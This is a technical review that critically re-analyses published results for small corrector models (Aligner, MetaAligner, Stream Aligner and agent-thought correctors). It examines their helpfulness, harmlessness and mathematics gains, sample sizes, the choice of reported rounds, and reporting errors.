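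Ji and colleagues see signs of scaling laws, the regular improvement of language models with size, in the summary scores. The evidence is thin, because there are only three sizes and the step from 2B to 7B also changes the underlying model from Gemma to Llama 2. The 2B average for summaries is also slightly off, since the eleven scores in the table average 38.5%, not 36.4%. Separate training runs of the same corrector could easily differ by more than the few points between sizes, given how much Aligner-7B's results for Claude 2 varied with the amount of training data. The rise in harmlessness with size is the most consistent pattern. On HarmfulQA, Aligner-13B has a higher gain than Aligner-2B for every upstream model except GPT-4.

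### Did the corrected answers become more truthful?

To check that the correctors weren't adding falsehoods, Ji and colleagues used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. The average gain was between 4.0% and 6.0%, depending on the corrector. Alpaca-7B gained the most, with 11.8% from Aligner-7B and 16.9% from Aligner-13B. Llama2-70B-Chat gained 9.1% from Aligner-7B, although it gained almost nothing from it on the harmful questions.

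The commercial models barely change on TruthfulQA. GPT-4 loses 0.5% with the 2B corrector, 1.2% with the 7B and 0.2% with the 13B. GPT-3.5's changes range from 0.0% to 0.7%, and Claude 2's from 0.5% to 2.0%. Ji and colleagues nevertheless write that Aligner-7B markedly improves GPT-4 "across all five dimensions", which include TruthfulQA.

The loss of 1.2% amounts to about ten questions. Whether chance could explain it depends on how many answers improved and how many got worse. If 25 improved and 35 got worse, the margin of error would be about 1.9 points, and the loss could easily be due to chance. If ten answers got worse and none improved, the loss would be hard to attribute to chance. In a separate comparison of human and GPT-4 verdicts, Aligner-2B raised GPT-4's honesty by about 1%, whereas the main table shows a loss of 0.5%. The correctors probably had little effect on the truthfulness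 of GPT-4's answers. For the weaker open models, the table supports the stronger claim that correction reduced errors of this kind.

Ji and colleagues also tested the two smaller correctors on tasks that the training was not meant to improve. Aligner-7B raised scores by an average of 2.9% on HumanEval (164 programming problems), 1.9% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 school and university subjects), 5.8% on MATH (school mathematics) and 14.4% on MT-Bench (80 varied instructions). GPT-4 gained 0.11% on MATH and 5.0% on MT-Bench, where the gain corresponds to a net four questions. These results suggest that the corrector mostly leaves technical answers alone, as an operator would want, but they don't show that a 7B model can improve GPT-4's mathematics.

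### Which figures should a reader quote?

Aligner's average net win rate for helpfulness on harmful questions was 18% to 22%, depending on the size of the corrector. With Aligner-7B, the average of the two tests ranged from about zero for Llama2-70B-Chat to 64% for Claude 2. The corresponding average for harmlessness was 22% to 26%, and the Aligner-7B results ranged from 3% for Llama2-70B-Chat to 59% for Alpaca-7B. For honesty, the average on TruthfulQA was 4% to 6%, with results close to zero for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

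The empathy and summary results should be reported separately from helpfulness and harmlessness. Average gains are 67% to 86% for empathy and, after correcting the 2B average, 38% to 60% for summaries. Aligner-7B improved GPT-4 by 17.5% for helpfulness and 26.9% for harmlessness on harmful questions, 27.7% for empathy and 6.2% for summaries.

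## How much does a corrector with several objectives improve answers?

Aligner's instruction is fixed, so users can't ask for a safer answer without also asking for a more helpful one. MetaAligner, which Yang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024, instead takes a list of qualities, each with a one-sentence description. The description for length, for example, specifies a concise response without redundant content. The list has no weights, so users can ask for humour but can't specify how much.

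Yang and colleagues trained separate MetaAligner correctors on three datasets, so no single corrector learned every quality. The HH-RLHF correctors learned harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The UltraFeedback correctors learned instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness from answers that GPT-4 had rated. The IMHI correctors learned to make explanations of mental health problems in social media posts more correct, informative and professional, using data that psychology PhD students had labelled.

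### How one pair of answers teaches several qualities

Each dataset contains questions with pairs of answers and a judgment of which answer is better on each quality. From each pair, Yang and colleagues built up to three training items. In one, they told the corrector to turn answer A into answer B and named the qualities on which B is better. In another, they told it to do the reverse and named the qualities on which A is better. If the answers tied on some qualities, they added an item that named those qualities and told the corrector to write an "equal" answer.

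In the paper's worked example, a user asks about cool countries to visit in Asia and then which one the assistant likes. In one answer, the assistant says it would love to visit Kolkata, or maybe Xi'an. In the other, it prefers Thailand and Japan for their strong culture and unique history. Reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer, scored the answers in this dataset. The Thailand answer scored higher on helpfulness (0.37 against 0.12) and harmlessness (2.17 against 2.15), while the Kolkata answer scored higher on humour (0.43 against 0.29). The corrector therefore learns to rewrite the Kolkata answer into the Thailand answer when the prompt lists harmlessness and helpfulness, and to do the reverse when it lists humour.

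Neither answer contains a joke or anything harmful. The harmlessness verdict rests on a gap of 0.02, and the paper's own formula shows how little that means. If *r_A* and *r_B* are the scores of two answers, the probability that people prefer A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of 0.02 gives 50.5%, so the label is almost a coin toss even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. The gap of 0.25 in helpfulness gives 56%. Reaching 60% would take a gap of about 0.4.

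One example can't show how common such small margins are, but the method does little to filter them out. Only about 6% of the HH-RLHF training items have an equal answer as their target, compared with 24% for UltraFeedback, where ratings run from 1 to 5 and ties are more common. Random errors in the labels partly cancel out over about 260,000 items, so they probably weaken the training more than they bias it. But the corrector also learns from them to rewrite harmless answers for the sake of harmlessness. Treating every gap below some threshold as a tie would have reduced the problem.

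The example also shows a difference from Aligner that is unrelated to the number of objectives. Aligner's training targets were mostly edited versions of the draft, whereas the Kolkata and Thailand answers were written separately and share almost no phrases. MetaAligner is therefore trained much more to replace answers than to repair them.

The corrector first learns to copy, as Aligner does. It then trains on the equal pairs, which show what can change without affecting a given quality, and finally on the pairs in which one answer is better. In a test on Llama2-Chat-7B, leaving out the equal pairs lowered the average win rate against the reference answers by 3.5 points on both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Leaving out the copying step lowered it by only 0.8 and 0.5 points, respectively.

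### How large were the gains?

Yang and colleagues built correctors with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and attached them to ten upstream models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, three of Vicuna, two of Google's Gemma, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. The gains below are reference win-rate gains in percentage points, not net win rates.

These are the HH-RLHF gains for four of the open models, with harmlessness first and helpfulness second:

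| Upstream model | 1.1B corrector | 7B corrector | 13B corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat-7B | +10.0 / +20.0 | +25.0 / +27.0 | +24.0 / +30.5 |
| Gemma-instruct-7B | +4.0 / +7.8 | +11.0 / +23.3 | +17.5 / +23.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | +11.5 / +10.8 | +19.5 / +18.8 | +19.0 / +19.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | +8.5 / +2.6 | +28.0 / +17.1 | +31.5 / +20.1 |
| Average of all ten | +6.4 / +10.3 | +19.9 / +20.2 | +20.3 / +22.2 |

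Using the 7B corrector instead of the 1.1B triples the average gain in harmlessness and doubles the gain in helpfulness. Using the 13B instead of the 7B adds almost nothing for harmlessness and two points for helpfulness. The gains tend to be smaller for larger and commercial upstream models, especially with the 1.1B corrector.

On UltraFeedback, honesty rose by an average of 11.47 points with the 1.1B corrector, 34.39 with the 7B and 43.79 with the 13B. Helpfulness rose by 8, 26 and 34 points. These gains are larger than those on HH-RLHF partly because the original answers were much weaker against the reference answers to begin with. Llama2-Chat-7B's original answers beat the HH-RLHF reference on helpfulness 55% of the time, but they beat the UltraFeedback reference on honesty only 12% of the time. The 7B corrector raised that to 48%, still less than half.

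The figures for individual models are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The UltraFeedback gains for the two smaller correctors are all consistent with a test of 300 questions, although the dataset's test split has 15,000 items. With 300 questions, the margin of error for one model could be as high as 8 points. The results also seem to contain some mistakes. The 1.1B corrector has identical HH-RLHF gains for Llama2-Chat-7B and Llama2-Chat-13B on all three qualities, and the text gives its average gain for Llama2-Chat-70B as 12.19 points, but the table supports 9.08.

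### Do helpfulness and harmlessness rise together?

On HH-RLHF, average helpfulness and harmlessness both rose in 29 of the 30 combinations of corrector and upstream model. The exception was Claude 3 Sonnet with the 1.1B corrector, where helpfulness rose 1.6 points but harmlessness fell 3.8. With the 7B corrector, the correlation between the gain in helpfulness and the gain in harmlessness was about zero across the ten upstream models. We can't tell from these averages whether the same answers improved in both ways.

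Naming several qualities may not be what makes them rise together. Yang and colleagues also trained a 7B version of Aligner on a single quality per dataset, using helpfulness for HH-RLHF and instruction following for UltraFeedback. These are the win rates against the reference for Llama2-Chat-7B (the uncorrected rates follow from the published gains):

| Quality judged | Uncorrected | Aligner-7B, trained on one quality | MetaAligner-7B |
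|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness | 52.5% | 72.0% | 77.5% |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | 55.0% | 81.9% | 82.0% |
| HH-RLHF: humour | 62.3% | 70.1% | 83.0% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 16.7% | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 12.0% | 44.2% | 48.0% |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 18.7% | 37.2% | 55.7% |
| UltraFeedback: helpfulness | 16.3% | 39.1% | 44.3% |

Training on helpfulness alone raised harmlessness by 19.5 points, more than three-quarters of MetaAligner's 25-point gain. Training on several objectives made a much larger difference to humour and truthfulness, where MetaAligner's gains were about twice as large as those from training on helpfulness alone, or more.

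The gains are shared partly because the labels overlap. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted how often two qualities favour different answers in a pair, leaving out ties. In UltraFeedback, helpfulness disagreed with instruction following in 16% of pairs, with honesty in 18% and with truthfulness in 19%. A corrector that learns to produce the more helpful answer will therefore usually produce the more honest one too, by GPT-4's ratings.

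Even when labels overlap, training on two objectives may not improve both. When Tsoi and Dönmez retrained a model on pairs of UltraFeedback objectives, it never improved on both at any weighting. Its answers had become repetitive and long, averaging up to about 970 words, and suppressing the repetition raised both scores. Two objectives can therefore appear to conflict when a fault in the writing is lowering both scores.

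Users can steer MetaAligner through its prompt, but only loosely. Yang and colleagues had the 7B corrector revise Llama2-Chat-70B's answers to 1,200 questions with only one quality in the prompt at a time, and GPT-4 scored the results from 0 to 10. Asking for better instruction following produced the best scores for that quality, but it also clearly raised the scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness.

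### What happens when qualities conflict?

Correction can fail when improving one quality harms another, as a small simulation in *Aligners* (Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates. The paper used a different design, with separate correctors for ethical, factual and helpful answers. Small classifiers called inspectors scored each answer, and the scores determined which corrector to apply. In the simulation, an answer was a list of 50 numbers, and each of two correctors shifted it in a fixed direction. The program repeatedly applied the corrector for whichever quality scored lower, until both scores passed 0.9 or it had made five attempts. It needed two corrections when the two directions were independent, and one when each correction also helped the other quality. When each correction harmed the other quality, the program never reached the target.

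A single corrector with a combined list of objectives avoids this back-and-forth, but it can't remove a conflict between them. When Yang and colleagues added fairness to the list for the 7B and 13B MetaAligners, the answers became fairer but less readable and less factual. They described a fair response as one that considers different points of view, which may make answers longer and add claims that could be wrong. Lou and colleagues saw a similar divergence with Stream Aligner, where helpfulness eventually fell over many rounds of correction while harmlessness kept rising.

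### Can it improve qualities it never trained on?

MetaAligner was not trained on six qualities: fairness, specificity, factuality, readability, avoiding repetition and conciseness. Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama2-Chat-70B's answers to 2,700 UltraFeedback questions, adding the new qualities to the prompt one by one until it listed ten. With the 7B corrector, specificity rose by 25.17 points, factuality by 14.5 and readability by 17.5. With all ten listed, the corrector's answers gained an average of 14.25 points on the six new qualities.

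The win rate for a quality usually jumped when its name was added to the prompt and then held steady. This is the best evidence that the corrector responds to the list of qualities in the prompt, because the corrector and the questions stayed the same. But some of the new qualities are close to ones the corrector had already trained on, as factuality is to truthfulness.

Results depended heavily on the corrector's size. The 1.1B version improved most of the new qualities only slightly. The average win rate on these qualities was 48.5% with the 7B version and 61.25% with the 13B. The smaller correctors did badly on conciseness, which often conflicts with helpfulness. Tsoi and Dönmez found that the more helpful answer was also more verbose in 77% of pairs in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings.

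Yang and colleagues warn that someone could misuse this flexibility by writing a description that steers answers towards sexism, racism or suicidal thoughts.

### Later correctors

An outside test found no benefit from MetaAligner. *DiffPO* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied it to two versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and scored the answers to HH-RLHF prompts with the reward model ArmoRM. The uncorrected answers scored 0.56 to 0.67 for helpfulness. With MetaAligner, helpfulness fell by 0.05 to 0.15 and harmlessness fell by 0.02 or 0.03. Both the upstream models and the scoring method differed from those of Yang and colleagues, so either could explain the reversal.

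DiffPO is a corrector that doesn't take a list of qualities to improve, but Chen and colleagues measured helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The 9B version raised GPT-4o's helpfulness score from 0.697 to 0.717 and its harmlessness score from 0.967 to 0.989. For a Llama 3 8B model that had already undergone further preference training, harmlessness rose from 0.915 to 0.983 but helpfulness fell from 0.739 to 0.721. These scores probably overstate DiffPO's improvements, because ArmoRM, which produced them, also chose the answers DiffPO was trained on.

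Some newer work handles several objectives without rewriting answers. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and Yu, 2026) presents a method that balances competing objectives as the model chooses each token, or piece of text.

Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) divided harmlessness into narrower objectives in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*. They trained six small add-ons for IBM's Granite 3.3 models, each for one type of harm, such as violence, profanity or social bias. A router picks the add-on that fits the answer. Two judge models, from the Llama and Mixtral families, compared each corrected answer with the harmful original. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, corrections from the 2B version won an average of 91% of comparisons with either judge. The win rate was lowest for sexual content, at 76% with one judge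 and 79% with the other.

But the same 2B Granite model without the add-ons won 99% and 94%, so the specialised training had no visible benefit on this test. Every original answer was labelled "unsafe", so almost any cautious rewrite would probably have beaten it. Campbell and colleagues didn't measure helpfulness, and they acknowledge that a correction aimed at one harm may become less relevant to the question. Their system also handles only one type of harm per answer, so it can't yet fix both problems in an answer that is violent and prejudiced.

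## How much does correcting sentence by sentence improve answers?

Aligner and MetaAligner start correcting after the upstream model has finished its answer, whereas Stream Aligner starts after the first sentence. In January 2025, Lou and colleagues reported that a Stream Aligner with 2 billion parameters improved the answers of Llama2-70B-Chat, a model from 2023, with net win rates of 41.2% for helpfulness and 36.0% for harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4.

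### How Stream Aligner works

The upstream model writes one sentence of its answer. The corrector receives the question, the answer so far and the new sentence, and either copies the sentence or rewrites it. The resulting sentence is added to the answer, and the upstream model continues as if it had written the whole answer itself. This repeats until the corrector returns nothing or the answer reaches a length limit.

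The training loss is the same as Aligner's, except that it uses single sentences instead of whole answers and takes the answer so far as an extra input. To build the training data, Lou and colleagues took 22,495 prompts from HH-RLHF and had five Alpaca and Llama models write answers to them. GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat then corrected the last sentence of each partial answer, following instructions to rewrite bad sentences, improve neutral ones and keep good ones.

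A mathematics problem in the paper shows why correcting sentence by sentence might draw more on the upstream model's knowledge. The problem gives *a* and *b* as the roots of x² − 4x + 5 = 0 and asks for a³ + a⁴b² + a²b⁴ + b³. The upstream model brings up the rule connecting the roots to the coefficients, but misstates it by using *a* and *b* for the coefficients too. Without correction, it reaches the wrong answer, 10. The corrector restates the rule with new letters, so that the roots of x² − px + q = 0 add up to *p* and multiply to *q*. The upstream model can then work out that the sum is 4 and the product is 5, so a³ + b³ is 4, the other two terms come to 150, and the answer is 154.

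Stream Aligner's corrector only has to repair one line, whereas Aligner's small corrector would have received the finished wrong answer and had to redo all the algebra after the mistake. Early repairs may also improve factual accuracy. In *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025) observed that text that follows an early error in an answer is more likely to be wrong.

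Unlike Aligner, the sentence-by-sentence loop requires the operator to send the partly written answer back to the upstream model after every sentence for it to continue. Not every commercial service allows this. Lou and colleagues tested only upstream models with public weights.

### Where do 41.2% and 36.0% come from?

Both figures come from round 7 of a results table in the preprint, where a round is one cycle of writing and correcting a sentence. These are the net win rates against Llama2-70B-Chat's ordinary answers:

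| Round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +46.9% | −30.6% |
| 1 | +63.2% | −29.2% |
| 2 | +70.9% | −32.7% |
| 3 | +76.1% | +9.7% |
| 4 | +73.4% | −23.1% |
| 5 | +62.7% | −13.0% |
| 6 | +51.0% | −12.0% |
| 7 | +41.2% | +36.0% |
| 8 | +27.9% | +20.0% |
| 9 | +17.5% | +25.0% |
| 10 | +9.9% | +22.2% |

Helpfulness peaks at round 3, then falls in every later round. Harmlessness is negative in six of the first seven rounds and rises by 48 points between rounds 6 and 7. If Lou and colleagues had stopped one round earlier, they would have reported that the corrector made answers more harmful.

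Each round adds a sentence, so the answers also get longer from round to round. Lou and colleagues blame the fall in helpfulness on answers that became too wordy. Round 0 must include some change, because an unchanged answer would tie with the original and score zero. Round 0 is probably an answer of one corrected sentence, which GPT-4 apparently rated more helpful than Llama2-70B-Chat's full reply in most cases.

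That is surprising, and brevity may be part of the explanation, since the judge's instructions included a warning against wordy answers. A fair control would compare the corrected answers with the upstream model's own answers, cut to the same number of sentences. Without it, the early helpfulness scores combine the effects of correcting an answer and shortening it.

The training examples suggest another reason helpfulness starts high and harmlessness starts low. In one, the upstream model ended its reply to a sexual question by refusing to give explicit content, and the correction replaced the refusal with a suggestion to look for sexual health resources. A judge told to ignore safety would probably prefer the correction, while a judge looking for harm might prefer the refusal.

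### Why does the choice of round matter?

Choosing a round after seeing all the results tends to overstate the gain, because the best round has usually benefited from chance. This bias is larger in smaller samples, and the harmlessness sample may be only a few dozen comparisons. With 25 comparisons and no ties, the standard error around a true score of zero is 1/√25, or 20 points. The highest of 11 independent scores is on average about 1.59 standard errors above the true value. A corrector with no effect on harmlessness would therefore score about +32% in its best round. With 700 comparisons, it would score about +6%.

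This calculation is only a rough guide, because Lou and colleagues don't publish the number of comparisons, and scores from neighbouring rounds probably share some errors. The last four harmlessness scores are also all positive and average 25.8%, which is better evidence of an improvement than the 36.0% alone, though it suggests a smaller one.

The table has no error bars. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is unstable, and the corrector also picks its words partly at random, so a second run on the same questions would produce different answers. The helpfulness curve is more trustworthy. Its scores roughly match what about 700 comparisons would give, and the margin of error would then be at most about 7 points, far too small to explain a fall from 76.1% to 9.9%.

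Round 7 has the best harmlessness score but not the best helpfulness score, although the abstract describes its helpfulness figure of 41.2% as part of a "maximum improvement". The abstract on the project's code page gives 76.1% for helpfulness and 36.0% for harmlessness. No single version of the system achieved both, because the 76.1% comes from round 3, where harmlessness was 9.7%. The conference version of the paper keeps the 41.2% and 36.0% but replaces the table with curves, so readers can't easily see how much the scores depend on the round.

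Researchers could report such a system better by choosing the number of rounds on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another, or by letting the loop run until the answer is complete, as it would for a user. The table has a column for complete answers, but only Aligner has a score in it. Stream Aligner's round 10 scores are probably the closest published substitute, with gains of 9.9% in helpfulness and 22.2% in harmlessness. Lou and colleagues write that the scores converge over many rounds, but helpfulness still fell by 8 points between the last two.

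In another variant, the corrector writes the rest of the answer itself after a set number of rounds. At round 3, this variant gained 46.4% in helpfulness and 50.0% in harmlessness, both higher than the headline gains. At round 4, its harmlessness score was −5.6%, which again suggests a very small sample. If the high scores are real, they are evidence against the gains coming from the upstream model's knowledge, because a 2B model wrote most of those answers.

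### Did Stream Aligner beat Aligner?

Lou and colleagues report that Aligner improved Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by 21.3% and its harmlessness by 7.2%. They say they compared Stream Aligner with Aligner-7B, but the figures match Aligner-2B's published scores on HarmfulQA. The mix-up doesn't favour Stream Aligner, since Aligner-7B did worse than Aligner-2B with Llama2-70B-Chat.

A bigger problem is that the two systems seem to have answered different questions, because Stream Aligner's test prompts came from BeaverTails or PKU-SafeRLHF, not HarmfulQA. They were also trained on different data. Any of these differences may explain the 20-point gap in helpfulness, which disappears by round 9, when Stream Aligner scores 17.5%. In harmlessness, Stream Aligner scores above Aligner's 7.2% in round 3 and from round 7 onwards, but below it in every other round.

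### Does it improve mathematics?

Mathematics is a cleaner test because each question has a known answer. GPT-4 only had to check whether the final answer matched it. The gain is the difference in accuracy between corrected and uncorrected answers. Lou and colleagues used only the first three of MATH's five difficulty levels, with 3,504 questions for training and 700 for testing.

| Upstream model | Corrector | Gain in accuracy |
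|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 8B | +3.5 points |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70B, 15 rounds | +3.6 points |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 70B, 20 rounds | +4.1 points |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 2B | +6.1 points |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 8B | +11.3 points |

The 11.3-point gain is too large to be sampling error on 700 questions. But the corrector is as big as the upstream model and learned from corrections by stronger models, so it may simply have been better at these problems. Llama3-8B-Instruct also had plenty of room to improve. Its initial accuracy was only 13.75%, according to a chart in the conference version, even though these were the easier questions.

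Improving Llama3-70B-Instruct is a more demanding test, because a small corrector is helping a much larger model. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points from 47%, or about 25 more correct answers. Whether chance could explain this gain depends on how many right answers the corrector made wrong. If it turned 60 wrong answers right and 35 right answers wrong, the margin of error would be about 2.7 points. If it changed the result on more than about 157 questions, counting both directions together, the gain would not be distinguishable from zero.

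The results with the 70B corrector support Lou and colleagues' explanation. If the corrector's own mathematical ability produced the gain, a 70B corrector should do much better than an 8B one, but after 15 rounds they performed almost equally well. The upstream model therefore probably did most of the mathematics, and the corrector caught some slips.

For mathematics, Lou and colleagues also trained Aligner themselves and ran it on the same upstream model, Llama3-70B-Instruct. Stream Aligner did better at all three corrector sizes, and its 2B version roughly matched a 70B Aligner. This is much better evidence for correcting sentence by sentence than the comparison on harmful questions. But all the gains on the chart are about 4 points or less, and the chart has no error bars.

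Mathematics scores also rose steadily with the number of rounds, so the choice of round is less of a problem. Corrected answers scored higher than uncorrected ones only after four rounds with one pair of models and six with another, presumably because a solution that stops after two lines has no final answer.

### How much time does it save?

Lou and colleagues found that Aligner took ten times as long as Stream Aligner to show its first piece of text. The user waits for the whole draft with Aligner but only for its first sentence with Stream Aligner, so the time saved should grow with the length of the answer. A tenfold difference fits drafts of about ten sentences. For a two-sentence draft, Stream Aligner would only halve the wait.

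Stream Aligner took 20% less time per token than Aligner, with the same upstream model and correctors of the same size. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the corrector writing more of the text, since it is usually smaller and faster than the upstream model. But if Stream Aligner's answer is more than 25% longer than Aligner's, it takes longer to finish, and wordiness was the fault that Lou and colleagues saw in later rounds.

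### Later correctors that work during generation

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 also step in before the upstream model has finished, though most have a different aim from Stream Aligner's. Streaming-VR, by Ko and colleagues, has a second language model check and correct facts while the first is still writing. They report that it made answers more accurate and was more efficient than earlier methods that wait for the whole answer. (DiffPO, despite its "sentence-level" label, is not a system of this kind, because Chen and colleagues apply it to complete answers.)

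In *Sanitize Your Responses*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the upstream model revise its own text instead of using a separate corrector. At each token, a small classifier uses the model's internal activity to estimate the probability that the text is revealing private information. If the average over the last few tokens passes a threshold, the system interrupts the model and prompts it to revise the passage. Most text needs no rewriting, which saves time, but the method requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

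*SentGuard* (2026) describes a checker that examines each sentence while the upstream model writes the next one, and shows users only sentences that pass. Stream Aligner can't overlap correcting and writing as easily, because the upstream model needs the corrected sentence before it can continue.

The closest successors to Stream Aligner correct AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file system. An agent typically writes a short "thought" about what to do next, acts, and looks at the result. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Thought-Aligner, a corrector that rewrites the thought before the agent acts on it. As in Stream Aligner, the upstream model then continues from the corrected text. Training follows Aligner's two stages: the corrector first learns to copy about 33,000 thoughts, then to correct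 about 41,000.

Jiang and colleagues tested Thought-Aligner on six upstream models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On ToolEmu, a set of simulated tasks, the 7B corrector raised the average share of safe runs from 55% to 95% and the share of helpful runs from 28% to 33%. Helpfulness rose for five of the models but fell for GPT-4.1, from 24.3% to 18.8%. *MirrorGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen.

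*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, September 2026) tested a corrector with newer upstream models and, unlike *Stream Aligner*, checked how much of the gain came from training the corrector. The two papers share an author, Yaodong Yang. The researchers trained a 14B corrector and attached it to ten agents. The tasks included some that looked risky but that the user was allowed to request, and some that looked routine but involved a forbidden action. On average, the corrector raised completion of the permitted tasks by 18.2 points and blocking of the forbidden ones by 5.4 points. With GPT-5.5, completion rose from 28.7% to 57.8%, and blocking stayed at 99.5%. But GPT-5.5's safety score across all the tasks, including openly harmful and plainly harmless ones, fell by 3.9 points.

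Yang, Mi and colleagues also tested the same set-up on four of the agents using a corrector without this training. It raised completion of the permitted tasks by an average of 14 points, compared with 24 for the trained corrector, so more than half of the trained corrector's gain came from simply having a second model rewrite the thought. The training mattered more for safety. With GPT-5.5, the untrained corrector reduced the share of forbidden actions blocked from 99.5% to 87.6%, while the trained one left it unchanged.

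## Do the gains shrink when the upstream model is stronger?

If correctors help stronger models less, gains measured in 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to what a corrector would do for a current model. But a model can be stronger because it has more parameters, because it knows more and reasons better, or because it has had more training against harmful answers (safety training). These don't always go together. Vicuna-33B, for example, is almost five times the size of Llama2-7B-Chat but had much less safety training. In the Aligner results, size alone explains little of the variation in gains. Models with more safety training mostly gain less in harmlessness, and more capable models gain less in accuracy.

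### Do larger upstream models gain less?

These are Aligner-7B's net win rates for harmlessness in the two families with three sizes of model:

| Upstream model | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +7.4% | +22.1% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +10.3% | +28.6% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +2.4% | +4.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | +15.9% | +29.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | +16.6% | +18.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | +55.9% | +33.6% |

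The largest model gained the least among the Llama 2 models but the most among the Vicuna models. The same is true with Aligner-2B and Aligner-13B, on both tests. Gains also vary widely among models of the same size. With Aligner-7B, the average harmlessness gains of the four upstream models with 7 billion parameters range from 9% for Beaver-7B to 59% for Alpaca-7B.

Vicuna-33B's large gain in the Aligner experiments is unlikely to be a fluke, because Yang and colleagues found something similar using different correctors, questions and a different measure. The 7B and 13B MetaAligners raised Vicuna-33B's win rate for harmlessness by 28.0 and 31.5 points, compared with 19.5 and 19.0 for Vicuna-7B. Vicuna-33B's original answers were probably more harmful than those of the smaller Vicuna models.

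Yang and colleagues report that MetaAligner's gains are smaller for larger upstream models in most model families. Their results cover three families (Llama 2 Chat, Gemma and Vicuna), ten qualities and three correctors, which allows 90 comparisons between the smallest and largest model in a family. The largest model gained less in 63 of them. It gained less in 24 of 30 comparisons with the 1.1B corrector, 22 of 30 with the 7B and 17 of 30 with the 13B. Chance alone would produce about 15. The decline is therefore clear with the 1.1B corrector but hardly visible with the 13B.

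Part of the decline also comes from how gains are measured, because larger models start with higher win rates and so have less room to improve. As a share of that room, MetaAligner-7B's gains were about the same for Llama2-Chat-70B as for Llama2-Chat-7B. On harmlessness, the 7B model's original answers beat the reference 52.5% of the time, which left 47.5 points to gain, and MetaAligner-7B added 25.0. The 70B model's original answers beat it 68.6% of the time, which left 31.4 points, and MetaAligner-7B added 16.6. Both gains are 53% of the points available. For helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the shares were 60% for the 7B model and 58% for the 70B model. Over all seven qualities on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, they averaged 47% and 50%, respectively.

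### Does safety training leave less to correct?

The cleanest comparison is between Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B, because Beaver-7B is Alpaca-7B with additional safety training. Aligner-7B improved harmlessness by 47.0% and 70.7% for Alpaca-7B, but by only 12.0% and 6.0% for Beaver-7B. Llama2-70B-Chat, which also had extensive safety training, gained 2.4% and 4.1%, although it differs from Alpaca-7B in many other ways.

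Ji and colleagues single out Beaver and the three Llama 2 Chat models as safety-trained. Aligner-7B's average harmlessness gain is 11.6% for these four models and 36.0% for Alpaca-7B and the three Vicunas. Its average helpfulness gain on the same questions is 9.9% for the safety-trained models and 27.6% for the others. The much smaller helpfulness gain for safety-trained models fits poorly with Ji and colleagues' claim that Aligner's main achievement with such models is to make over-cautious answers more helpful.

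A safe model has few harmful answers to correct, so even a perfect corrector can't win many comparisons on harmlessness. Let *k* be the share of comparisons in which the judge picks a winner, and *v* the share of those that the rewrite wins. Then:

net win rate = k · (2v − 1)

For Llama2-70B-Chat on BeaverTails, the judge picked a winner in 59 of 698 comparisons, so *k* is 8.5%. The rewrite won 64% of those 59, which gives the reported gain of 2.4%. If it had won all of them, the gain would have been only 8.5%.

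Larger correctors don't consistently improve Llama2-70B-Chat's harmlessness more than smaller ones do. The gains with the 2B, 7B and 13B correctors are 5.5%, 2.4% and 1.9% on BeaverTails, and 7.2%, 4.1% and 7.6% on HarmfulQA. This suggests that the corrector's lack of ability isn't the main limit on the gains.

The training data also limits the gains. Ji and colleagues found that Llama2-70B-Chat's answers already scored higher for safety, on average, than the corrected answers Aligner learned from. A corrector that imitates its training data has few examples of how to make such answers safer, and may make some of them worse.

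A separate experiment suggests that large models without safety training have as much to gain as small ones. Ji and colleagues took Alpaca-7B and the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, which had been trained on Alpaca's instructions, and fine-tuned them on answers that Aligner had corrected. Averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on harmlessness by 63.7%, 59.6% and 61.6%, so the 70B model was still far from safe despite having ten times as many parameters as the smallest. This experiment isn't a direct test of plug-in correction, because it changed the models' weights and the 70B model learned from a larger corrector than the other two.

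Ji and colleagues also prompted Aligner to concentrate on one quality and compared the results with its ordinary corrections. With GPT-4 and Llama3-70B-Instruct as the upstream models, asking for more helpfulness produced further gains of 21.7% and 14.0%, while asking for more harmlessness produced only 0.2% and 2.1%. Ordinary corrections apparently left little harm that the judge could detect.

### Why are GPT-4 and Claude 2 exceptions?

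Aligner-7B's harmlessness gains were 25.8% and 28.0% for GPT-4 and 30.3% and 42.1% for Claude 2, all above the averages for the eleven models. Both models had also had safety training, which should have made their gains small. GPT-3.5, which is older and less capable than GPT-4, gained only 9.3% and 7.0%.

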